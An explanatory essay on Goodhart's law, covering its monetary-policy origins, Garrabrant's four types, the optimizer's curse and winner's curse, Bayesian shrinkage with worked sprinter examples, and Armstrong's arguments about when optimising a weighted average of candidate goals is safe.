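# When optimising a proxy is safe: regressional Goodhart, known correct models and adversarial pressure

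## Proxies, goals and the four ways optimisation separates them

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Exam marks stand in for learning, and waiting times for the quality of a hospital. People adopt a proxy because it has tracked the goal in the cases they have seen. Goodhart's law is the claim that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it, that is, chooses options or changes the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

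The claim does not hold in every case. A coach who picks sprinters by their training times gets fast sprinters, and a choosier coach gets faster ones. To say when optimising a proxy still serves the goal, we need a more exact description of what the optimiser does.

### A regulator with a threshold

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model. A regulator, such as a central bank, a coach or a piece of software, faces a set of possible states. Each state s has a goal value G(s), which is how good the state is by the regulator's standards, and a proxy value M(s). The regulator does not know G, so it sets a threshold c and admits exactly the states with M(s) ≥ c.

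The error X is the proxy's value minus the goal's value, so M = G + X. A state with a large positive error looks better than it is. The goal and proxy must be on a common scale. If they have different units, as height and sporting ability do, we can express each as a distance above or below its average.

Optimisation pressure is the strength of the filter. The regulator increases it by raising the threshold c or, in a common variant, by taking the best of a thousand candidates instead of the best of ten. Manheim and Garrabrant use the threshold for convenience and mention other kinds of selection, such as evolution, in which the survivors of one generation determine which states are likely in the next. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimisation.

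### Goodhart's sentence and its later wording

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation through an intermediate target, a monetary aggregate, which is one of several measures of the money in an economy. Each bank tended to choose the aggregate that had had the most stable relation to national income. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in a conference paper that he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

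By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry that a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the central banks had chosen as targets. He made this point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his paper as the first to refer to Goodhart's law.

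In the same entry, Goodhart called the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It did draw on real experience. In *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, Goodhart (1992) recalled a period when equations for the demand for money "multiplied like rabbits" and economists would pronounce an equation stable shortly before it failed.

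Most people know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote this in a 1997 article on audit in British universities, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician who kept a page on the law's history, judged her version shorter and more general than the original. It also makes a different claim. Goodhart described a tendency in a regularity, which is a relation between two quantities, while Strathern's sentence concerns the measure alone and allows no exceptions. Her version also drops the phrase about control, which conveyed that the central banks were trying to change inflation by changing the money supply, rather than choosing from a list of economies.

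Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is similar to both and may be older. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His example was school tests, which can be a good sign of achievement under ordinary teaching but lose that value once teachers aim at the scores. Campbell's wording, unlike the other two, includes a cause, which is that people have a stake in the indicator.

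### Four types, one basketball team

In his 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. Garrabrant was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The post and the summary in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) illustrate the mechanisms with height as a proxy for basketball ability. Suppose a coach wants good players but can observe only how tall people are.

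**Regressional Goodhart.** Tall people are better at basketball on average, because height helps. But the player Garrabrant took to be the best at the time was 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m), and a random 7-foot (2.13 m) person in their twenties would probably not be as good. Selecting for height selects for ability and also for error, which here means everything that separates a person's height from their ability. People in the top one per cent for height are therefore typically less able than people in the top one per cent for ability. Regression to the mean and the winner's curse (the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated the prize) are examples of the same effect. Garrabrant called this type "by far the most benign" of the four and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal are not identical. If nothing else is wrong, the tallest candidate is still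 the best choice for a coach selecting by height.

**Extremal Goodhart.** Optimisation can select a case so extreme that the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a coach had learned from people of ordinary height that taller players are better, and then searched the whole world for the tallest person. The coach would have found someone like Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 m. Wadlow owed his height to a pituitary disorder, wore leg braces, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and could barely have played. The coach could hardly have spotted the danger in the data, because people that tall are too rare to affect the overall correlation much. A less thorough search would have found a better player.

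**Causal Goodhart.** Suppose next that the coach measures his players in their shoes and orders thick soles for everyone. Every measured height rises by five centimetres and nobody plays better. Being taller does help a player, but the soles raise the measurement without making anyone taller. Garrabrant's example reverses the roles of height and basketball. Someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. In both examples the correlation is real, but the person changes something that doesn't cause what they want.

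**Adversarial Goodhart.** Finally, suppose the coach only announces that he recruits by height. Aspiring players start to overstate their height. The heights on his list were accurate while nothing depended on them, but become inaccurate because he uses them to recruit. In Garrabrant's general description, an agent with its own goal, such as getting a contract, has a reason to make high proxy values coincide with that goal, and so to stop them from coinciding with the coach's goal.

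The thick soles and the false statements put the same wrong number on the coach's list, and only the person responsible differs. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point about a teacher who alters grades. The case is causal if the teacher is the regulator, but it is a different case if the teacher is an agent whom someone else regulates.

### Selecting, intervening and reacting

Two distinctions run through these examples, and most of what anyone can prove about proxies depends on them.

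A regulator can select among existing cases or intervene to produce new ones. Selection leaves each case as it was. People over two metres tall have the same skills before and after the coach invites them, so what he knows about the population, including how ability varies with height, still applies to the group he admits. An intervention changes the cases, and the coach has no data on men of 1.95 m who wear thick soles, although he has plenty on people who measure two metres. Garrabrant uses this difference as a test for causal Goodhart, which disappears if one merely samples a world with a high proxy value and does nothing to bring that value about. He gives the example of choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs, where causal Goodhart cannot arise because choosing an algorithm does not alter how well it performs. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection,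 but they can also occur when a regulator intervenes.

The world can also be passive, or it can contain agents who react. In a passive world, announcing a rule does not change the joint distribution of goal and proxy, but when agents react, the distribution depends on the rule. A model that fitted every past observation can then become false because somebody used it, and more observations from before the rule would not have helped. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Goodhart considered it the core of his own law, since people change their behaviour when a new means of control gives them an incentive to meet the target. He thought his law was somewhat broader because the authorities react too. Once they have set a target, they want to be seen to meet it, and may ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

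People who react to a proxy can make it misleading without intervening on anything. Suppose a players' agent learns that a club shortlists by height, and sends it the tall clients whom no other club would take. The listed heights are accurate and no player has changed, but the agent has selected players whose height overstates their ability. The club's old estimate of a tall applicant's ability is therefore now too high.

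### Disputes about the taxonomy

Some readers of Garrabrant's post deny that the regressional type is an instance of Goodhart's law. Even if taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, the coach only selects, and nobody cheats, selecting by height will still miss the best player. But height was a decent, imperfect measure before the coach used it, and it remains one among the tallest candidates. Goodhart's wording requires a regularity to collapse and Strathern's requires the measure to stop being good, and neither has happened. On this view, the regressional type is just the truism that people who cannot measure something perfectly cannot optimise it perfectly.

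Manheim and Garrabrant disagree and call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental type, arguing that any inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail. Selection also usually weakens the relation between proxy and goal in a technical sense. Height and ability are less correlated within the admitted group than in the whole population, because the filter has removed most of the variation in height. The critics dismiss this as irrelevant, and on the wording of the law they are right. Regressional Goodhart still matters for anyone who relies on proxies, since a coach who reads M as if it were G will overrate his team, and in the simplest model he will overrate it more the harder he selects.

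Fronsdal (2024), in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, offers a measure that clarifies the disagreement. For an optimiser that takes small steps in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the measure is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one that would raise the goal fastest. The cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide. Fronsdal identifies the regressional mechanism with any value below 1, and the extremal mechanism with a stretch of the process in which the value is negative. Small enough steps still improve the goal when the value is between 0 and 1, though more slowly than they could, and make it worse when the value is negative. People who want to reserve Goodhart's name for outright harm would in effect use it only for negative values.

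The adversarial type has drawn the opposite complaint, that it is too broad. Garrabrant defines the other three types by what happens to a statistical or causal relation, but defines this one by who is responsible. Fronsdal objects that the adversarial type does not belong beside the other three, because an adversary can exploit any of them, and proposes two separate lists. The first lists the mechanisms by which a proxy fails. The second lists how a failure comes about, either naively, when someone honestly tries to optimise the proxy, or adversarially, when an agent exploits the proxy for a different end. Other critics would split the adversarial type further, because an employee who falsifies a report has little in common with one who responds sensibly to a badly designed bonus scheme.

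Manheim and Garrabrant had conceded much of this in 2018. They wrote that reacting agents produce their effects through the earlier types, and they separated agents who had conflicting goals all along from agents whose goals the regulator has altered with an incentive. Fronsdal's arrangement is tidier, but the adversarial case remains just as important, because whether a distribution estimated yesterday will hold tomorrow depends on whether an agent is reacting, whichever mechanism that agent uses.

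Garrabrant regards the adversarial type as the primary mechanism behind the original law, and the history mostly supports him. Goodhart's explanation is based on incentives, and McIntyre's page cites an older reference book that attributes the law to how easily financial institutions devise new kinds of asset. Those institutions wanted profit and had no ill will towards the Bank of England, but in this literature an agent counts as adversarial if it has its own goal and responds to the rule.

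Other causes complicate this evidence, though. Goodhart granted that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974 would have weakened the old relations anyway. Each central bank had also picked the aggregate with the best record, and the best of several noisy records is usually best partly by luck, so some disappointment was likely even if nobody reacted. This is regressional Goodhart in the choice of the proxy, and it can explain a decline in the relation but hardly a collapse.

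One episode in monetary history probably contained at least two of the four types, which call for different remedies. A regulator that faces only the regressional type can keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value and correct its expectations, whereas one that faces the extremal type may do better by searching less. "Safe" can mean either that more optimisation pressure does not lower the expected value of the goal, or that the regulator can predict how much of the goal it will get. Whether a proxy is safe to optimise in either sense depends on assumptions about the error, the model, the regulator's actions and the other agents.

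## What selection on a noisy proxy does

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest of the four types to calculate with. If a coach only selects, nobody reacts to him, and the error is ordinary random noise, one formula gives the expected value of the goal at any proxy value. We can use that formula to check both senses of "safe".

### The normal model

The coach wants sprinters of high ability G. He holds one time trial and converts each result to a score M = G + X, where higher is better. The error X covers wind, a bad night's sleep and the coach's timing mistakes. Assume that G and X are independent and normally distributed (following a bell curve) with mean zero. Their variances (squared standard deviations) are σ_G² and σ_X². The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of M is σ_G² + σ_X².

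To find the ability to expect from a runner who scores m, look for the multiple bM of the score that leaves a remainder G − bM uncorrelated with M. The covariance of G and M is σ_G², because X has nothing to do with G. The covariance of the remainder and M is therefore σ_G² − b(σ_G² + σ_X²), which is zero when

b = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_X²).

If jointly normal quantities are uncorrelated, they are also independent. Knowing the score therefore adds no information about the remainder, whose mean stays at zero, and so

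E[G | M = m] = b · m.

The factor b is the goal's share of the proxy's variance. If the error has a quarter of the variance of ability, b is 0.8, and a score of 2 gives an expected ability of 1.6. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because b lies between 0 and 1 and so moves every estimate towards the average. When the means are not zero, the formula applies to distances from the means.

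If the coach repeats the trial with independent errors, the runners who scored m the first time will average b · m. This is regression to the mean. Runners with high first scores tend to have had lucky errors, and those with low scores unlucky ones. The new errors average zero, so the fast runners do worse on average and the slow ones better, without any change in effort.

This happens even if the stopwatch is unbiased, so that runners of ability g score g on average. But the coach has to infer ability from the score, and the average ability of runners who score m is not m.

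### The best of a thousand

Suppose G and X each have a standard deviation of 1, and the coach picks the top scorer of 1,000 runners. M then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and b is one half. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* collects exact values and approximations for these maxima. The expected maximum for any other normal distribution is the standard normal value times the standard deviation, plus the mean. The winner's score therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. The winner's expected ability is half that, about 2.3, compared with about 3.2 for the ablest runner in the pool.

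| Runners in the pool | Winner's score | Winner's expected ability | Ability of the best runner in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Under these assumptions, a larger pool always raises the winner's expected ability, although each further gain takes many more runners. The proxy is therefore safe to optimise in the sense that more pressure does not lower the expected goal. A coach who takes the scores literally will overestimate the winner's ability, on average by about 1.1 with ten runners and 3.4 with a million, because half of the expected winning score is error whatever the size of the pool. The winner's expected ability is 71% of the best available in every row, which matches the correlation between ability and score.

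The winner is usually not the ablest runner, but the coach can't identify the ablest runner from the scores, and choosing anyone but the winner would be worse on average. Expected ability is b · m, with the same b for everybody, so ranking by expected ability gives the same order as ranking by score. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, credits this observation to Garrabrant and treats it as a sign that nobody has yet stated the exact conditions under which optimising a proxy goes wrong.

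### The optimizer's curse

The disappointment requires neither normal distributions nor any assumption about how ability varies. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved a more general result about decision analysis, the practice of estimating the value of each option and recommending the highest. They define an option's true value as what an analyst would calculate with unlimited time and money. A firm might spend $50,000 on consultants to estimate a value that would cost millions to calculate properly. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth no more than its estimate, and usually less.

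*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's true value is at most the best option's, and its estimate is at least the best option's. The chosen option's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. That difference averages zero for the best option, because nobody picked that option for its estimate, so it must average zero or more for the chosen option.

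Smith and Winkler's basic example has three options that are all worth zero, with independent, normally distributed estimates whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty.

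The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share errors. If a company compares several ways of developing one oil field, a wrong guess about how much oil is there raises or lowers all the estimates together. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. The analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks one that is. If the errors are identical, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and the bias disappears.

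Real options usually differ in value, so Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, still with unit noise. The figures they first published fell quickly as the spacing Δ grew, but Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed that the figures were wrong. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation and published new figures.

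| Spacing Δ | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With the corrected figures, the curse persists even when the options differ clearly. At a spacing of 1.0, the decision-maker picks the right option nearly three times in four, but the curse is still more than half a standard deviation of the noise. The old figures are still in circulation, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

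The optimizer's curse is closely related to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. In an auction, many people estimate the value of one item, whereas in Smith and Winkler's setting one person estimates the values of many options, but the statistics are the same. Writers on experiments now use "winner's curse" for both.

### When noise changes the choice

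So far the noise variance has been the same for every option. If it differs, the options have different shrinkage factors, and the option with the highest proxy value may not have the highest expected goal value.

Suppose ability has variance 1 and a single time trial has error variance 4. One runner scores 3 in one trial. Another averages 2 over four trials, which reduces the error variance to 1. The factor b is one fifth for the first runner and one half for the second, so their expected abilities are 0.6 and 1.0, and the coach should take the second runner despite the lower score.

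Arbital's entry has a more drastic example, due to Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent has unbiased estimates of the value of ten actions and takes the action with the highest estimate. Five of the actions are each worth 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are each worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100.

The entry says only that the agent is likely to pick a bad action, but the probability is roughly nine in ten. The largest of five standard normal draws averages 1.16, so the best-looking good action has an estimate of about 12.3. A bad action beats that if its error exceeds about 32, a third of the error's standard deviation, which happens 37% of the time. The chance that all five bad actions fall short is therefore about 0.63 to the fifth power, or one in ten. The highest of the five bad estimates averages 96.

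An agent that follows the estimates gets about −17 on average, while an agent that picks at random gets −5. More selection pressure makes the outcome worse. With ten actions of each kind instead of five, the agent picks a bad one about 99% of the time. Each action's error is still normal and unbiased, but its size now depends on the action's value, which breaks the assumption that G and X are independent. Most of the extreme estimates come from highly uncertain options, which here are also the bad ones.

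A reader of Muehlhauser's post produced a milder version with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box had a label showing the number of coins inside plus a random error, and a second number showing how large the error could be. One label read 50 and had no error. The other nine could be wrong by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of them read 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, so a player who chose the box with the highest label would have got 45 coins instead of 50.

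Such comparisons are common outside games. Muehlhauser's post opens with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who doubted a complicated analysis that gave one cause an astronomical expected value. Readers pointed out that Karnofsky had to weigh moderate, fairly reliable estimates against enormous, very uncertain ones. Correcting equally noisy estimates would only have lowered his expectations, but correcting these could change where the money goes. Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. With normally distributed values and errors, it means shrinking each estimate by its own factor before ranking the options.

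### An inflated forecast and a wrong choice

Selection on a noisy proxy thus makes the forecast for the chosen option too high, and it can also lead the decision-maker to choose an option that is not the best. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman uses the name only for the inflated forecast and notes that the optimizer need not be making bad decisions.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two harms with an identity. They call the winning estimate minus the winner's true value the selective winner's curse, and the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option the global winner's curse. The selective curse minus the global curse is regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option.

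| | Three options, spacing 1.0 | Best of 1,000 runners |
|---|---|---|
| Selective winner's curse | 0.54 | 2.29 |
| Global winner's curse | 0.22 | 1.34 |
| Regret | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The global figure for the three options is 0.22, which Smith and Winkler printed by mistake. Their other wrong figures also match the global quantity, so the original simulation seems to have compared the winning estimate with the value of the best option instead of the value of the option that won.

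Regret alone does not show that anyone chose badly. The coach loses 0.95 compared with someone who can see ability directly, but no rule using the same scores would have done better. In Yudkowsky's example the loss is partly avoidable, because an agent who knew how noisy the estimates were could have discounted the wild ones.

A remedy for one harm may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Berman and colleagues used simulated data to compare corrections for randomised experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. Some corrections use the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how far selection has inflated the winning result, and then subtract that amount. These improve the forecast without changing the choice. Sample splitting uses half of the data to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its value. This removes the bias from the forecast but bases the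 choice on half the evidence. By their formula, with 50 people in each of two groups and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a manager picks the worse treatment 16% of the time with all the data and 24% of the time with half. They recommend the uncorrected estimates for minimising regret.

### Online experiments and self-improving systems

Technology companies regularly run into this bias. They test thousands of product changes on random samples of users, launch those with good results, and add up the measured gains. A change is more likely to be launched if chance has inflated its result, so the total overstates the true gain.

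Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested corrections on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. The uncorrected estimates differed from the repeat results by an average of 1.280 thousandths. Shrinking every estimate by a rule with one common setting, much as in the normal model, reduced the error to 1.121. A method that shrinks very large effects less reduced it to 1.012, about a fifth below the uncorrected figure. The common rule had pulled some real successes too far towards the average. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, instead change how the policy is chosen, looking for one whose improvement over the current policy is likely to be statistically significant.

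The same selection happens in AI systems that improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping whichever scores better on a small test. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time. They used a selection test to decide which version to keep and checked the results on 600 other questions. In a preregistered study, the final score on the selection test exceeded accuracy on the other questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

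Hu and Tang also analyse an extreme case, which they label regressional Goodhart. Suppose every proposed change is equally harmful and the system draws fresh test questions each time. Noise will make some changes look like improvements, and the system will keep them. A change whose true effect is one noise standard deviation below zero has about a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, and those that do look helpful by half a standard deviation on average. Performance falls with each change the system keeps, even though each is recorded as a gain, and considering more candidates at once speeds the decline. This cannot happen in the normal model of the thousand runners, because abler runners tend to score higher. When the candidates do not differ in quality, searching harder only finds larger errors, and the system would do better to keep what it has.

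The experiments came fairly close to these conditions. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later proposals improved on the current instructions. Some exploratory runs got worse over time, but the registered study did not reproduce the decline. None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried reliably beat keeping whichever instructions scored higher, so in these runs the inflated scores were a much clearer problem than the choice of which instructions to keep.

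## What a known correct model guarantees

Smith and Winkler's remedy corrects both the forecast and the choice if the analyst knows the distributions of the true values and the errors. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the options' true values before any estimate comes in, and adds a description of how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates to give a posterior distribution over the true values. The analyst then ranks the options by posterior mean, E[G | data], the expected value of the goal given everything observed. For the sprinters in the normal model, the posterior mean is the shrunken score b · m.

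"Everything observed" includes the estimates for the other options. Suppose a tailwind of unknown strength helps all 1,000 runners equally, and the wind, ability and remaining error each have variance 1. A coach who looks at each score separately attributes a third of its variance to ability, and forecasts an ability of about 1.5 for the winner. But a coach who averages all the scores can estimate the wind almost exactly, subtract it from the winner's score and halve what remains, which gives the correct forecast of 2.3.

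### Why the disappointment disappears

Write Ĝ_i for the posterior mean of option i and k for the option the analyst chooses. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out the proof that expected disappointment is zero:

E[G_k − Ĝ_k] = E_data[ E[G_k | data] − Ĝ_k ] = E_data[ Ĝ_k − Ĝ_k ] = 0.

The first step averages over the true values that could lie behind a given set of data, and then over the data. Fixing the data also fixes k, because the analyst chose k using only the data. The average true value of option k is then its posterior mean by definition, so the difference is zero for every set of data.

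The two-stage average is known as the tower property of expectations. The optimizer's curse does not violate this property, because a raw estimate is not the expected true value given the data, but it seemed to, which puzzled a reader of Gelman's *The optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler call the issue "proper conditioning". A raw estimate is unbiased given the true value, but the analyst knows only the data when choosing, and the posterior mean is the estimate that is unbiased given the data. If b is one half, the coach can pick out the runners who scored 3, and their ability averages 1.5, which is their posterior mean. Runners whose ability is 3 also have an average posterior mean of 1.5, which is too low, but the coach cannot tell which runners they are.

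The proof shows that the highest posterior mean needs no second correction. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, and that the highest of these should disappoint too. But the highest of a thousand posterior means averages 2.3, and so does the ability of the runner it belongs to, so shrinking it again would make the forecast too low. The coach also doesn't need a separate correction for the number of runners, because b does not depend on it.

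The proof never uses the fact that k has the highest posterior mean. A coach who picks the first runner in the alphabet and forecasts that runner's posterior mean will not be disappointed on average either. Accurate forecasts are therefore no evidence of good choices, which need a separate argument. Let j be the option that some other rule would pick from the same data. By the same two-stage average,

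E[G_k] − E[G_j] = E_data[ Ĝ_k − Ĝ_j ] ≥ 0,

because k has the highest posterior mean for every set of data. No rule that uses the same data does better on average, and any rule that sometimes picks an option with a lower posterior mean does worse.

### Three senses of "safe"

A known correct model makes optimisation safe in the sense that the regulator can predict, on average, how much of the goal it will get. With such a model, adding options also never lowers the expected goal. If a list of ten options grows to twenty, the regulator could still ignore the new ones and choose as before. Choosing by posterior mean gives an expected goal at least as high as any other rule, including that one.

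Yudkowsky's ten actions show how much the model can matter. An agent that followed the raw estimates got about −17. An agent with a correct model knows that five actions are worth 10 and have small errors, and that five are worth −20 and have enormous errors, but not which are which. An estimate of 96 then almost certainly belongs to a bad action. The agent picks the action whose estimate is closest to 10, which is a good action about 98% of the time, and gets about 9.5 on average.

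A third sense of "safe" concerns single outcomes instead of averages. A cautious regulator may want to limit the probability or the size of a serious loss, and the two guarantees do neither. Suppose a regulator can have 10 for certain, and then gets a second option worth 100 with probability 0.6 and −110 with probability 0.4. Its mean is 16, so the regulator takes it. The forecast is right on average and the expected goal has risen from 10 to 16, but the chance of a loss has risen from zero to 40%. We could make both outcomes more extreme without changing the mean, so the theorem does not limit the size of the loss.

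The *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, also cautions that the action with the highest posterior mean may turn out badly, even though the agent could not have chosen better with what it knew.

A correct model also shows when the risk is small, as it is in many cases. If the best of the thousand runners scored 4.6, that runner's ability has a posterior mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the chance that it is below 1 is about 3%. A regulator can also include its dislike of large losses in the goal, for example by counting a loss of 110 as much more than eleven times as bad as a loss of 10. The regulator is then more cautious, but is still maximising an average.

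Ben-Haim describes a rule in which the analyst sets the lowest acceptable value and picks the option that would still meet it under the largest error, measured in multiples of each estimate's typical error. The runner who scored 3 has an error standard deviation of 2, and the runner who averaged 2 has an error standard deviation of 1. Under this rule, a coach who needs an ability of at least 0 should prefer the second runner, who would still meet the requirement if the estimate were 2 standard deviations too high, compared with 1.5 for the first. A coach who needs at least 1.5 should prefer the first runner, whose margin is 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for the second. The rule needs no prior, but the margin is not a probability, and the option with the widest margin may not be the one most likely to meet the requirement. Ben-Haim therefore studies when ranking options by margin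 gives the same order as ranking them by their probability of meeting the requirement.

### When the raw proxy gives the same choice

In the normal model with equal noise, computing posterior means changes the forecast but not the ranking. The raw proxy and the posterior mean rank options identically whenever the same increasing function maps every option's proxy value to its posterior mean. Unequal noise and unequal priors break this condition because the function then differs between options. For example, suppose b is one half for everyone. A runner from a club whose members average 1 scores 2, and a novice from a group that averages 0 scores 2.4. The club runner's posterior mean is 1.5, halfway between the club average and the score, while the novice's is 1.2, so the coach should take the club runner.

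Even if all the options share one curve, that curve has to rise. If the errors are independent of the goal, it is enough for the logarithm of the error's probability density to be concave (never curving upwards), as it is for the normal distribution. A higher score is then always evidence for higher abilities over lower ones.

The *AISC team report* gives examples in which the expected goal does not keep rising with the proxy. In one, each action's error is normal, but its standard deviation varies between actions and the agent cannot see it. The standard deviations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.3. The expected goal rises with the proxy at first, then falls back towards the prior mean, because a moderately high proxy value is decent evidence of a good action, whereas a huge one is mostly evidence of a large error. Choosing the action with the highest proxy value is therefore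 a mistake, even though all the actions look equally noisy beforehand.

In another of the team's examples, the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. A simplified version has abilities between −0.5 and 0.5 and a faulty timer that adds exactly −1, 0 or 1 to each score. A runner who scores 0.4 must have an ability of 0.4, but one who scores 0.6 must have gained a point from the timer, so their ability is −0.4. As scores increase, the posterior mean of ability rises, falls and rises again, so selecting on the raw proxy can do harm in the middle of the range as well as at the extremes. A coach who knows how the timer fails will choose correctly between any two runners.

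### Several candidate goals

A regulator may also be unsure which of several goals is the right one. The posterior mean covers this case by weighting each candidate goal by its probability and adding the results. The outcome can look like a typical case of Goodhart's law.

Suppose a regulator gives probability 0.6 to one goal and 0.4 to another, and must divide one unit of resources between them. If returns are linear, a share x for the likelier goal has an expected value of

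0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

which is highest at x = 1. The likelier goal gets everything, and there is a 40% chance that the regulator achieves nothing of value. If instead each goal's value is the square root of the resources it gets, the regulator maximises 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x). At the best division the last bit of resources is worth the same in both places, so 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x). Squaring gives x/(1 − x) = 2.25, so x is about 0.69. The likelier goal now gets 69% and the other 31%, although the probabilities have not changed.

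Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that the lopsided outcome is correct when returns are linear. In his example, a robot can stand on a left or a right square, with an empty square between them. Its goal is either to spend turns on the left (50.1% probability) or to spend them on the right (49.9%). The best policy is to go left and stay there. Dividing the time would waste a turn in the middle at every crossing. Armstrong points out that even an advocate of the right-hand goal would have accepted the rule "serve the likelier goal" before learning which goal that was, if each had an even chance of being the likelier one.

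Armstrong concludes that people find such outcomes alarming because they know something about their goals that the example leaves out. They believe that returns diminish, and that a universe with twice the friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both. In a variant of the example, the reward from a square is 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there, which falls very slowly as n grows. If the robot also gives later turns less weight, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares for ever, as long as neither probability is zero.

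Armstrong lists four conditions under which we need not worry too much about Goodhart effects. One is that the regulator maximises the weighted average of the candidate goals rather than pursuing only the likeliest one. These two policies make the same choice between the left and right squares, but they can differ in other cases. If a third square is worth 0.7 per turn under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand goal, its average value is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left square. A robot that pursues only the likeliest goal would not choose the third square.

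The goals must also be on comparable scales. A goal with a probability of 1% and a possible score of 1,000 contributes up to 10 to the average, so it outweighs a goal with a probability of 99% and a maximum of 1. Armstrong classes some cases of extremal Goodhart as this problem, since a badly specified goal may allow enormous scores in situations nobody foresaw. Rescaling the goals removes the problem, but every standard method introduces its own distortion. The regulator's model must also explicitly include any diminishing returns.

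The remaining condition, which Armstrong considers the hardest to ensure, is that the right goal is among the candidates and the method doesn't make it artificially improbable. Learning methods often favour simple hypotheses, and what people want is probably complicated, so a crude substitute may get more weight than the right goal. In a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he defends averaging against more conservative rules, arguing that any good reason for caution can be weighed within the average. But he concedes that the Goodhart problem always remains if the model omits key variables.

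Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's first post, noted that it assumes the robot cannot learn anything more about the right goal. In the linear example, a regulator that commits at once gets 0.6 on average, while one that first finds out which goal is right gets 1. The regulator should therefore be willing to use up to 40% of its resources to find out. This is consistent with the theorem as long as asking is one of the options.

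### What "known and correct" includes

The proof rests on one broad requirement, that the analyst's posterior mean for the chosen option equals the actual average in such cases. It does not assume normal distributions, independent errors or a world that does not react to the analyst.

| The model must correctly describe | For the coach, this means |
|---|---|
| The prior | How ability varies among the runners he will test |
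| The noise | How large the errors are, and how they vary from runner to runner |
| The dependence between goal and error | Whether weaker runners get more erratic timings, for example |
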